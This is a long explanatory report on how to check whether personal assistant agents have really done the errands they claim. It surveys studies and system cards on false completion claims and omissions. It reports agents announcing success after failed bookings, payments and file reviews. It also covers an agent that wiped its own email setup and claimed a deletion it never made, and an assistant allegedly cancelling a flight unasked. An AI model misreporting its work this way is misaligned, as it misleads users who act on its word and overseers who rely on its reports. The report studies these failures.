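# Checking whether a personal assistant agent has done the errand it says it has done

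## What a completion claim says and what makes it false

A personal assistant agent is a computer program that runs everyday errands for a person, such as booking tables and tickets, sending email, paying bills and asking shops for refunds. It uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produces text in reply to text. Other software connects the model to tools, which are operations such as opening a web page, searching a mailbox, adding a calendar entry or paying by card. The model writes a command to use a tool, the software runs the command and returns the result, and the model reads the result before it writes the next command. When it has no more commands to give, it writes a closing message to the user and stops. A run is one such attempt, from request to closing message. The record is the log of the run, with the commands, the tools' results,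 any screenshots and the closing message.

Companies already offer agents of this kind to the public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes one that has its own computer in the cloud, fills in web forms, sends email, pays with a single-use card number, and keeps working after its owner closes the app. Muse asks for permission before it sends an email or buys something, and its owner can inspect a full record of what it has done. Someone who handed over a dinner booking to get on with other things will probably act on the closing message without reading that record.

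A completion claim is a statement by the agent that the errand, or some part of it, is done. In some systems, the agent makes this claim by setting a status field to "success" instead of writing a sentence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that reports a "refund of $686 processed to your card" when the airline's database holds no such refund. The customer would have tried something else if the agent had crashed or refused, but has no reason to look again after this message.

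### One errand, several claims

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four on Friday at 7 pm, pay a deposit of at most £20, and email the three guests. The agent later replies: "All done! Your table for four is booked for Friday at 7 pm. I paid the deposit and emailed your guests." This reply makes at least six claims, and the facts that would make them true are in different places.

| Words in the closing message | What makes them true | Where the fact can be found |
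|---|---|---|
| "Your table is booked" | The restaurant holds a confirmed reservation in the user's name | The restaurant's booking system |
| "for four" | That reservation is for four people | The restaurant's booking system |
| "for Friday at 7 pm" | The reservation is for 7 pm on the Friday the user meant | The restaurant's booking system, and the user's head |
| "I paid the deposit" | One payment went from the user to the restaurant, and the restaurant counts it towards this reservation | The bank and the restaurant |
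| "emailed your guests" | A message with the right place, date and time went to the right address for each of the three | The user's sent mail |
| "All done" | Everything above, and the deposit was no more than £20 | All of these |

The user set a £20 limit in the request, but the agent's reply doesn't mention it. If the agent pays £35, "All done" is false even though "I paid the deposit" is true, because "All done" covers everything the user asked for, including the limit.

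In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) split coding agents' reports in this way, comparing each checkable statement with the record as a separate claim. In one of their cases, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, but the directory held only 10. A single verdict on the whole report would have either rejected the four real files or accepted the wrong count. A dinner booking can go wrong in the same way if the reservation is real but for the wrong number of people.

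### False claims, honest failures and omissions

A false completion claim is one that contradicts the record or the end state. The end state is what the accounts, mailboxes and businesses' systems hold after the run. An honest failure is a run in which the agent did not complete the errand and told the user so. Advani calls a false completion claim "false success", while other researchers call it "overclaiming" or "unfaithfulness".

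*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about detecting false completion reports from a model's internal activity, judges a report by two yes/no questions. The first, E (execution), is whether the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required. The second, R (report), is whether the final report claims or strongly implies that it did. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The report is faithful when E = R and false when E < R, which means that it claims or strongly implies a completion the record doesn't support.

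On the dinner errand there are four possible combinations:

- The agent gets the table, pays £15, emails all three guests and writes "All done". E = 1 and R = 1, an ordinary success.
- The restaurant is full on Friday. The agent writes that it found no table and has neither paid nor emailed anyone. E = 0 and R = 0. This is an honest failure, and Xu and colleagues count it as faithful.
- The booking page rejects the card and drops the reservation, and the agent writes "All done". E = 0 and R = 1, a false completion claim.
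- Everything goes through, but the agent writes that it could not complete the booking. E = 1 and R = 0. Xu and colleagues leave this case out of their study as conservative reporting. It can still cost the user something, for instance a second table and a second deposit.

The definition also handles substitutes sensibly. If the restaurant has nothing at 7 pm and the agent books a table for 7.30, the errand is not complete, so E = 0. If the agent reports that it took 7.30 because 7 was full, R = 0 as well and the report is faithful. If it reports only that the table is booked as requested, the report is false.

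However, two judgements on a whole errand are too coarse when the agent has done only part of it. Say the agent books the table, pays the deposit, emails two guests, and finds no address for the third. It then writes "Your table is booked and the deposit is paid", without mentioning the emails. Both claims are true, but the user will think all three guests know about dinner. This is an omission, where the closing message doesn't mention unfinished work but doesn't explicitly claim that it was done.

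Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) treat omissions as a separate category in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files and sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything. They call both the omissions and the explicit claims misleading. Xu and colleagues count an omission as false if the message "strongly implies" completion, and otherwise don't count it. The same closing message can therefore be classified differently in different papers, which affects comparisons of their rates.

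A message that reports both success and failure causes a related difficulty. Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs by their wording, using one list of phrases for asserting success and another for admitting failure. A message such as "The table has been booked, but I was unable to email Sam" matches both lists, so this method classes it as ambiguous. But the message makes two clear claims, that the table was booked and that the email was not sent, and each can be checked separately.

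### Results, actions and intentions

"The table is booked" is a claim about a result, while "I called the restaurant" is a claim about an action. A checker can judge the first from the end state and the second from the record of the agent's actions. The difference is easy to overlook because agents tend to put both claims in one sentence, even though either can be true while the other is false.

Suppose the agent phones a restaurant, and the person who answers promises to ring back about Friday. If the agent then writes "I called the restaurant and your table is booked", the claim is false because nobody has booked the table yet. If the agent instead books through a web form and writes that it phoned, the claim is false even though the user has a table. This can matter if, for example, a guest uses a wheelchair and the user believes that somebody at the restaurant heard about it.

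Advani studies claims about results. A program compares the end state with what the task required, and a run counts as a false success if it failed but the agent claimed completion. Smyth and colleagues study claims about actions. Their standard example is an agent that reports having read a file it never opened, which they count as an overclaim even if the finished review is good.

A false completion claim can look convincing when the agent has taken real actions. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to a different place from the one the user's change request was tracking, so the requested delivery had not happened. The same mistake can happen with bookings. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), a simulated test of agents that deal with online platforms for a user, gives the agent separate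 commands to book and to confirm. The booking command only creates an order for review, which is not binding until the agent confirms it. If the agent stops after the first command, it has in a sense "booked" a table, but the restaurant is not holding it.

A completion claim is also false if the agent makes it before doing the errand, even if it does the errand later. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips. In both, the agent tried a delivery route before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. In one run the agent acknowledged the error, but in the other it wrote that it had delivered the clips. Both agents later obtained permission and delivered the clips by another route, so the end states matched and a check of the end state alone could not distinguish the runs.

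A false completion claim does not prove that the agent lied. Lying requires an intention to deceive, and a record of commands and replies does not show one. The agent may have misread an error page, or mistaken a form it had filled in for one it had submitted. Xu and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a mismatch between report and record, and Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming so that nobody has to infer intent. Leaving intent out makes a claim much easier to check.

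### Asserted and attested evidence

Checking a claim requires evidence that does not merely repeat it. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers, labels each piece of evidence as asserted or attested. Asserted evidence is what the agent says or intended. Attested evidence is an observation of the state itself, such as a file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after the action. The agent's closing message is asserted evidence, however detailed it is. A screenshot of the booking form with "4 people, Friday, 7 pm" filled in is also asserted evidence if it was taken before the agent pressed the button, because it shows only what the agent was about to request. In *VeriCUA*, asserted evidence can help decide where to look next but cannot by itself establish that the agent met a requirement.

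Attested evidence also has limits, because it supports claims only about the state that somebody observed. Sun and colleagues give the example of edited text on a screen, which supports a claim about what the screen displays. Checking whether the program saved the text requires looking at the file. In the dinner errand, three messages in the sent-mail folder are attested evidence that they left the user's mailbox, but not that anyone received them.

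Evidence can also leave a claim undecided, and there is a simple way to make this exact. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) starts from the set S of all states the world might be in. The agent's evidence, written σ, is the set of those states that could have produced what the agent observed. A claim, written φ, is the set of states in which it is true. Three cases follow:

- If every state in σ is also in φ (σ ⊆ φ), the evidence shows that the claim is true.
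- If no state in σ is in φ (σ ∩ φ = ∅), the evidence shows that it is false.
- If some states in σ are in φ and others are not, the claim is open.

Let φ be "the restaurant holds a table for four on Friday at 7 pm", and suppose the last page the agent saw read "Thank you, we have received your request". The restaurant could show that page whether it has reserved the table or has yet to look at the request, so the claim is open. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately builds this situation into its tests by using two versions of a task. An operation returns the same ambiguous reply in both versions but takes effect in only one. An agent that announces success based on that reply will be right only in the version where the operation took effect, and only by luck.

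Such a claim is unsupported, which is weaker than false. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two and warn that a gap in support does not by itself show that a claim is untrue. The judgement E above does not distinguish them, because E is 0 both when the record shows a failure and when it merely fails to show a success. That did little harm in the experiments of Xu and colleagues, whose failing tasks were impossible to complete as asked. On a real errand, the difference determines what the user should do next. If a reservation was never made, the user should look for another restaurant, but if the claim that it was made is only unsupported, the user should phone the restaurant to check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checking system in which every finding must point to the place where its evidence can be found. In a similar case, the system rejects the finding that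 an agent emailed a report because it can retrieve nothing from the place given. The email may still have been sent, but the user has no grounds yet for believing that it was.

### Why household errands are hard to check

Researchers can tell which claims are false because they built the environment in which the agent acted. AppWorld, one of the test collections that Advani uses, simulates personal apps for email, calendars, payments and shopping, and each task comes with programs that test whether the right changes took place. Nobody writes such programs for a real errand like arranging a dinner on Friday, so the user has to work out from a sentence or two of instructions what the accounts should look like afterwards.

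Much of the end state is also stored in systems that other people control. Sun and colleagues' checker can read files and databases on the machine the agent used, and a user can open their own sent mail and bank statement. But the reservation is an entry in the restaurant's system, which the user cannot search. They see only what the restaurant chooses to display or send.

Some failures appear only after the agent has reported success. A guest's mail server can return a message an hour after the agent reports sending it, and a restaurant can hold a table on Tuesday and cancel it on Thursday. *OptionWorld* (2026) tests assistants in simulated households over 60 days, where a late reply may settle only part of an issue and the agent may have to notice that something expected has *not* happened. A check made when the agent sends its closing message cannot cover these later events. It can establish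 that the restaurant held the table on Tuesday afternoon, which is useful but slightly less than the user wants.

The last difficulty is that the request itself may be incomplete. The errand above, for example, never names a restaurant. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants on mobile phones, is based on the observation that real requests often leave out such details. It requires the agent to infer what it can (the user's usual restaurant, from past reservations) and ask about the rest. An agent that guesses without asking may book a confirmed table for four, on Friday at 7 pm, for a £15 deposit, at a steakhouse, for a party with two vegetarians. Web pages can also add things the user didn't request. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, as on real checkout pages, an agent that leaves the optional extras alone keeps whatever the page has already selected. Every claim in the closing message could then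 be true, and every fact in the table above as it should be, but the user would still have to ring the restaurant.

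## How often agents claim success falsely

Someone who reads "All done" wants to know how often such messages are false. Most published rates instead measure how often an agent claims success after it has failed. One figure can be five times the other on the same set of runs, so it helps to check which denominator each study uses before comparing them.

### One count, several percentages

Advani's larger data set comes from tau2-bench, a simulated test of customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a flight changed or an order refunded. The agent talks to the customer and works in the company's systems. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the one a correct run would have left. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models from the test's public leaderboard. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failed runs the agent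 claimed success in its last message.

Those 616 false claims are 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs. A user who has been told an errand is done needs to know what share of success claims are false, which also depends on how many true claims the agent makes. Advani doesn't count the true ones, but if every successful run ended in a claim, there were 8,146 + 616 = 8,762 success claims and about 7% of them were false. If only four in five successful runs ended in a clear claim, the share would be about 9%.

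The same calculation works for any agent. Let f be the share of runs that fail, c the share of failed runs that end in a success claim, and s the share of successful runs that end in one. Then:

share of success claims that are false = f × c / (f × c + (1 − f) × s)

For tau2-bench, f is 0.175 and c is 0.356, and setting s to 1 gives the 7% above. If an agent failed half its runs but claimed success after a failure just as often as these agents did, about 26% of its success claims would be false, nearly four times the share for tau2-bench. To judge how far to trust a success claim, a user therefore needs to know how often the agent fails at that kind of errand, as well as how often it claims success when it fails.

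The table shows how much this varies across the three kinds of company in tau2-bench. The figures for false claims in airlines and retail are approximate because they come from rounded percentages, and the last column again assumes that every successful run ended in a claim.

| Company | Runs | Failures | False claims | Share of failures | Share of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | about 11% |
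| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | about 7% |

An airline customer who believed every success message would have been wrong about one time in nine, and a telecom customer about one time in 240.

### How reliable the count is

The count of 616 depends on two lists of phrases that Advani used to sort the closing messages. The first includes "successfully", "has been" and "all set", and the second includes "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". The 616 messages match only the first list. Another 361 messages, from about a fifth of all failures, are ambiguous because they match both lists or neither. If all of these were false claims, the total would rise to 56% of failures and about 11% of success claims.

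The lists are crude enough that "your request has been denied" would count as a claim of success, because it contains "has been". To check the method, Advani had a person read 200 failures, half labelled as false claims and half as honest failures. The person agreed with the label in 91.5% of cases.

Some of the 616 may be closer to omissions than to false claims. A run fails if any part of the final database is wrong, while a message counts as a false claim if it asserts success about anything. If an agent cancels the right booking, refunds the wrong amount and writes "your booking has been cancelled", the run has failed and the message matches the first list, but the message is true. The label check only partly addresses this problem. The person who did it saw the full record and may have noticed such cases, but was asked to put each closing message into a category, which is less demanding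 than testing every statement in it.

GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, the two Anthropic models in around 30–35%, the Gemini models and GLM-5 in around 40–50%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%. The Qwen model writes out long reasoning before it acts, so reasoning at length evidently doesn't prevent false claims. A model that rarely fails could mislead fewer customers than one that fails often, even if it claims success in a larger share of its failures.

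### Why telecom may be different

In the airline and retail tests, only the agent can change the company's records, and the customer has to rely on its account of what happened. In the telecom test, the customer can check independently. This suggests that false claims are less frequent there because it is hard to tell a customer that the phone works again when they can see it has no signal. The equivalent in the dinner errand would be a user who could read the restaurant's reservation book while the agent was still writing its message.

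The labelling probably doesn't account for the gap. Even if all of the roughly 80 ambiguous telecom failures were false claims, false claims would make up only about 21% of telecom failures, less than half the airline figure. But the telecom test differs from the others in more than what the customer can see. Its tasks include fixing faults on a device, where a failure may be more obvious to the agent too. Agents also failed only 11% of the telecom runs, compared with 22% in each of the other two tests. And if a company told its agents to pass unsolved faults to a technician, many of their failures would be honest whether or not the customer could see anything.

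Advani presents the result as an observation, not a causal finding, because there is only one test of this kind and it produced 15 false claims. A better experiment would keep the tasks the same and vary only whether the customer could check. Until someone runs it, the telecom figure is fairly weak evidence that having a second party who can see the state reduces false claims.

### Email, payments, shopping and music

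AppWorld simulates personal apps, so it is closer to the work of a personal assistant. It also avoids the problem with phrases, because an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field. Advani compares this field with the results of programs that test the end state. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they set a status.

The same agents wrote "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false. That is ten times the tau2-bench share, although c is only about twice as high. Most of the difference is because these agents failed more often, in about three-quarters of the runs where they gave a status. If they had failed only as often as the tau2-bench agents but had still been as ready to report success, about 14% of their success reports would have been false.

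These figures describe old models and a selected group of agents. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which date from around 2024 and are much weaker than current models. AppWorld's published runs cover four agent designs, or ways of connecting a model to its tools and telling it how to proceed. Two of the designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". Advani excluded both designs because a status that never varies isn't an assessment, and including them could only have raised the rate. Advani also left out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without setting a status.

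The rate varied by app. When agents failed a task, they reported success 94.5% of the time if it involved the music app Spotify, 91.9% for the notes app SimpleNote, and 65.2% for Amazon, the lowest rate. Advani's explanation is that a shopping task requires a definite action, such as placing an order, so a failure is harder to miss, whereas a music task may consist mostly of looking things up. This is mildly encouraging for bookings and payments, which also require a definite action, but 65% is still very high.

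Surprisingly, agents that failed were most likely to claim success on easy tasks. They did so in 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on medium tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success had used 23 commands on average, while those that admitted failure had used 37. Many of the former seem to have done a little work and stopped. On the hardest tasks, the pattern reversed, with an average of 51 commands before a false report and 34 before an admission of failure. A success report may still be more reliable on an easy task than on a hard one, since agents presumably fail easy tasks less often.

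### Errands with simulated businesses

Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to the dinner errand, *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*. They work for Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo, one of the systems they tested. They built a simulated world of restaurants, shops, clinics, airlines and other businesses, each with its own website, inbox and phone line. Simulated friends, landlords and tradespeople write back to the agent, and a simulated user answers its questions.

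The agents attempted each task three times. After each run, programs checked each business's records and each mailbox to see, for example, whether the agent had made the booking for the right person and what it had paid. The researchers used other language models to judge whatever the programs could not settle. They compared Fo with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and with three models that had the same tools as Fo but only a one-sentence instruction to act for the user. They also ran Fo without its guardrails, the checks that can hold back an action, such as sending an email, until the user approves it.

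Completion rates give f for errands of this kind. The right-hand column of the table below comes from a separate set of 12 tasks that tempt the agent to state something it has no source for.

| System | Errands completed | Runs with a false or unsourced statement |
|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 0 of 32 |
| Fo without guardrails | 70% | 2 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 5 of 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 7 of 34 |
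| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 8 of 35 |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 6 of 35 |

The failure rates are high partly because the researchers built the errands around setbacks such as a declined card, a full restaurant or a fee that appears at checkout. The rates also vary by type of errand. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 74 of 90 runs that required finding a detail in the user's contacts or documents, but only 38 of 80 shopping runs.

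The right-hand column counts false claims of completion, such as reporting an order the agent never placed, but it also counts inventing a restaurant's opening hours or attributing one person's letter to another. The tasks were designed to provoke such statements, so the column doesn't show how often they occur on ordinary errands. The samples are also small. Fo made no false or unsourced claim in 20 runs on a narrower set of eight tasks, but Olieslagers and colleagues calculate that its true rate could still be as high as 14%.

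How the failed runs ended is more informative. The researchers separate runs in which the agent finished with a mistake from runs in which it stopped early, gave up, handed the task to a person or asked a needless question. Wajo's blog post *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 6% of Fo's runs ended in a mistake, compared with 11–24% for the three models with basic instructions and 32% for OpenClaw. By this count, mistakes account for about a fifth of Fo's failures and more than half of OpenClaw's. Most false claims are probably in these runs, because an agent that finishes with a mistake has probably not detected it and so reports success, whereas one that stops early usually leaves the user some sign that the task isn't done.

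A mistake doesn't always produce a false claim, though. In one task, the user asked for a set of candles costing up to $70, and the shop's cart page displayed a discount code. Claude Opus 5.5 missed the code in all three runs and paid $62, which it reported accurately. These runs counted as failures because a careful assistant would have used the code.

The comparison between systems calls for caution. Wajo wrote the tasks, ran the tests and made the winning product, Fo, and it says Fo was built to catch the kind of failures it tested for. OpenClaw also had fewer tools than Fo, which explains part of the gap. The researchers haven't yet measured how often the judging models agree with people, although they read every violation that the graders flagged in the tasks about trust. Of the 43 they read for Claude Opus 5.5, they considered 15 clear, 25 open to dispute and 3 errors by the grader.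 Wajo's interest in Fo is less likely to have affected the results for the three models with basic instructions, which suggest that a capable model without much help fails between a third and a half of difficult errands.

### Everyday tasks on live websites

Simulated businesses may be easier to deal with than real ones. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from early 2026 or before on 153 everyday tasks, such as buying groceries, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 real websites. Its software blocks the request that would complete the task before it reaches the website, to avoid placing real orders. A judging model then compares the run and the blocked request with those of a person who did the same task.

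The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, and the worst completed 3.3%. Many runs ended at pages designed to block bots, which simulated websites normally don't have. In many others, the agent filled in the forms and reached the last page but never pressed the submit button. Stronger models have come out since, so the success rates are probably out of date, but errands on the open web involve these sorts of obstacles.

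Zhang and colleagues don't report how often agents in *ClawBench* claimed success falsely. They describe one run as a false completion, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged a food order correct although the website had not received a valid one. *ClawBench* would also be poorly suited to counting such claims, because its software blocks the final request. No agent sees a genuine confirmation page, and even one that did everything right could not truthfully write that it had placed the order.

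In May 2026, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard had a single entry for the later version of the test, which has 130 tasks. The agent sent the right type of final request to the right web address in 63 runs, but a judging model found that the content matched what the user had asked for in only 24. In the other 39, the agent submitted a request with an error such as the wrong item or delivery address. To the agent, such a run looks much like a success. One model's results on one set of tasks don't establish a general rate, but they suggest that submitting a form doesn't always complete the errand.

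### Reviewing files

Smyth and colleagues report the highest recent figures. They tested twelve models, all released in 2026 or shortly before, on long file reviews. In each of five scenarios, an agent had to go through a set of documents or computer code and report problems. The study counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file reached the agent, which is a generous standard. Even so, the agents failed to cover at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

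The report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of them and didn't mention the gap in another 213. It admitted the gap in the remaining 152. Overall, 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report. If the agent also claimed a complete review every time it had done one, 366 of its claims were true and 409 were false, so a claim of completeness was correct about 47% of the time.

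The ranking of models depends heavily on whether omissions count as misleading. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, by far the lowest share, but didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and never left a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 therefore looks much more honest than Claude Opus 5 if only explicit claims count, but less honest if omissions count too. With both counted, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest misleading share of all twelve models and GPT-5.6-luna had the highest, at 96.2%.

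The false reports also concealed faults that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the faults, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but their users knew that some files remained unread.

These rates shouldn't be applied directly to errands. They concern claims about an action, reading files, whereas most claims about a booking concern results. A rejected card also usually produces an error message, which a skipped file doesn't. The researchers made the scenarios demanding, with many files and evidence spread across several of them, because simpler scenarios didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They state that the rates don't generalise to all tasks.

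The closest parallel in a personal assistant's work is an errand that involves a lot of searching. An agent that writes "I went through your emails and none of your guests has an allergy" makes the same type of claim as the agents in this study. Nothing would go visibly wrong if it had read only half of the emails.

### Household robots

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 short robot tasks in simulated houses, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The models saw only what the robot's camera saw, received no signal that an action had worked, and were supposed to end each task with a report on the state of things. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a false report in 69.9% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. Across the ten models analysed in detail, 65–88% of the false reports of success came when the robot had made no progress towards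 the goal. The missing feedback makes this test harsher than most errands, where websites and mail programs send replies. But even when the researchers told the models whether the robot's path was blocked or an object was out of reach, false reports by GPT-5.4 fell by less than four percentage points. Those by Claude Sonnet 4 fell by 23 points, but it completed and correctly reported only about 1% more of the tasks.

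### What the laboratories report

Companies that develop large language models publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before releasing it. In 2026 these cards began to explicitly address false claims of completion. Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 includes a score for "false completion claims", as Smyth and colleagues note, and so does its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in the model's coding work.

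According to a company blog's account of the Fable 5 card (Digital Applied, 2026), Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session in which tests were failing and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and a slightly higher 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. These figures suggest a large improvement since Sonnet 4.6, but they also compare a mid-range model with two larger ones.

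Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a different weakness. When the model delegates parts of a task to other agents, called subagents, it sometimes passes their claims on to the user without checking them. An assistant that delegated the phone call to the restaurant could therefore repeat a false "they've confirmed".

In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with and without some extra safety filters, Anthropic reports that false completion claims were less frequent than in Mythos 5. It also reports that the new model is less honest under pressure than other recent models and more often follows standing instructions to lie. The company that runs a personal assistant normally writes those instructions.

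Anthropic's own tests suggest progress, at least since early 2026, but it is hard to say how much of it would reach users. Only 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries in Anthropic's test were dishonest, yet in the study by Smyth and colleagues it explicitly claimed a complete review in 73.6% of its incomplete runs. In Anthropic's test, the model only has to report failing tests that appear in the session it is summarising. The file reviews in the other study require the agent to keep track of what it hasn't read, without any signal that the work is incomplete.

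Errands involve both situations. When a card payment fails, the agent has a visible failure to report, so the low figure may be the better guide. When the agent has forgotten one of three guests, the figure from the file reviews is probably closer. These figures don't cover the newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI have both released since then.

### Assistants that people actually use

None of these studies or system cards reports how often a commercial assistant working in its customers' real accounts falsely claims to have finished a task. Olieslagers and colleagues explain one reason this is hard to measure. The commercial assistants most similar to Fo run only inside their makers' own services, and outsiders cannot connect them to a simulated world and grade the results automatically.

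Some evidence comes from real use, but it doesn't fill the gap. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 sessions with coding agents, in which inaccurate reports by the agent made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure alone can't be used to work out how many sessions contained an inaccurate report. Olieslagers and colleagues mention a study in which researchers attacked OpenClaw agents running on live systems and saw them report tasks as done when they weren't, but these were case studies. For commercial products, the evidence is mainly stories from users and journalists about assistants that invented a phone number or misdescribed what they had done. Wajo collects some of these in its post.

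Wajo also describes *Assistant Benchmark*, a public website that tests commercial assistants directly. People score each product from 1 to 10 on several qualities, using one task for each quality, and the latest run determines the score. This method covers products that nobody can test automatically, but it can't measure how often an assistant makes false claims. If an assistant made a false claim on one errand in ten, a single run would miss the problem nine times out of ten. Olieslagers and colleagues calculate that it takes about 300 runs without a failure to support a claim that the true failure rate is below about 1%. The companies that run these assistants handle enough errands to collect that many results, and they hold the records.

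## How false claims arise in bookings, email and payments

The mistake behind a false closing message usually happens earlier in the run. For example, an agent presses a button that does nothing, or misreads a page, and then reports the errand as if that step had worked. The table lists six points in the dinner errand where this can happen, and the sign each tends to leave in the record.

| What goes wrong | Example on the dinner errand | Sign in the record |
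|---|---|---|
| A submission has no effect | The agent presses "Book", but the page only reloads | No confirmation or order number follows the submission |
| The agent misreads a page | It takes "request received" for a confirmation | The words on the page don't support the claim |
| The agent invents content in place of a blocked tool | It can't open the contacts and makes up an address for Sam | An error, followed by a detail that no tool returned |
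| The agent does part of the errand and reports the whole | It emails two guests and writes "All done" | Fewer actions than the request called for |
| A request is still waiting for a reply | The restaurant has promised to ring back | The exchange ends with a question or a promise |
| The agent passes on a helper's claim | A second agent reports that it phoned and got the table | The only evidence is another agent's message |

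### Submissions that have no effect

Web forms can fail without an obvious error. If the login has expired or the form needs a phone number, pressing "Book" may only reload the page, perhaps with a line of red text at the top. An agent that assumes that pressing the button made the booking will then report a reservation that the restaurant never made.

A command can also work but act in the wrong place. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a case from a live experiment in February 2026. They set up six assistants using OpenClaw, the open-source software that Olieslagers and colleagues also tested, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. The assistants ran around the clock on their own virtual machines, with ProtonMail email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty researchers gave them ordinary requests and also tried to break them.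 The set-up didn't follow OpenClaw's security advice against letting several people instruct one agent.

Shapira gave an agent called Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. When Ash revealed that it was keeping a secret, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it looked for alternatives and suggested resetting the whole email account. She approved the reset, then confirmed it when Ash asked again. Ash then wrote "Email account RESET completed" and claimed to have deleted the secret, but it had only wiped the email set-up on its own machine, which cut off its access to the mailbox. Its owner checked the mailbox on ProtonMail's website and found the email still there.

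On Ash's machine, an email that no longer existed would have looked the same as one it could no longer reach. Only checking ProtonMail's copy could show whether the email still existed. "Comparing accounts before and after an errand" discusses this kind of evidence. Similarly, deleting a dinner from the user's calendar doesn't cancel the reservation.

According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm, Claire Vo disconnected a commercial assistant called Instinct from her Google account in August 2026. Three hours later, it summarised some of her emails. The connection was off, but Instinct had kept copies. Nothing in this account shows that Instinct made a false claim, but someone who saw that the connection was off could easily have assumed that the copies were gone too.

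### Misread pages

In one documented run, an agent read a page correctly but still ended with a false claim. A tester asked agents to log in to a practice website, where a "Logout" link replaces the "Login" link after a successful login. An agent using Llama-3.3-70B entered the username and password, pressed the login button, and correctly noted that the "Logout" link showed it had logged in. It then clicked that link, which logged it out and brought back the "Login" link. Its final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

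No error message appeared. The same thing happened in 34 of 89 runs with this Llama model, while an agent using Mistral Small stopped after logging in and succeeded every time. When the tester added three harmless links above "Logout", the Llama agent did not fail in any of 26 runs. It seems to have had a habit of clicking the first link on the page, which was no longer "Logout", so it probably hadn't learned when to stop.

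A restaurant's website may show a "Cancel reservation" button only when there is a reservation to cancel. An agent could correctly take the button as proof of the booking, then press it, cancelling the booking, and still report success. Its record would contain good evidence that the restaurant had held the table, so a checker would have to notice that this evidence came before the cancellation.

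The tester also interrupted some logins by clearing the website's cookies, which sent the agent back to the login page. Mistral Small then admitted failure in 18 of 20 runs. Across 160 uninterrupted runs of four tasks with two models, no agent admitted failure, although many runs failed. One person ran these tests and nobody else has repeated them, but the pattern matches Advani's suggestion that agents report failures more honestly when the failures are obvious.

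An agent can lose its user money by mistaking a link that takes an action for one that gives information. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) repeats a complaint from a user who asked Instinct to look up a flight's cancellation terms. Instinct allegedly cancelled the flight before showing what this would cost. The complaint doesn't establish why, but many travel websites show the terms only after the user starts to cancel.

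### Blocked tools and invented content

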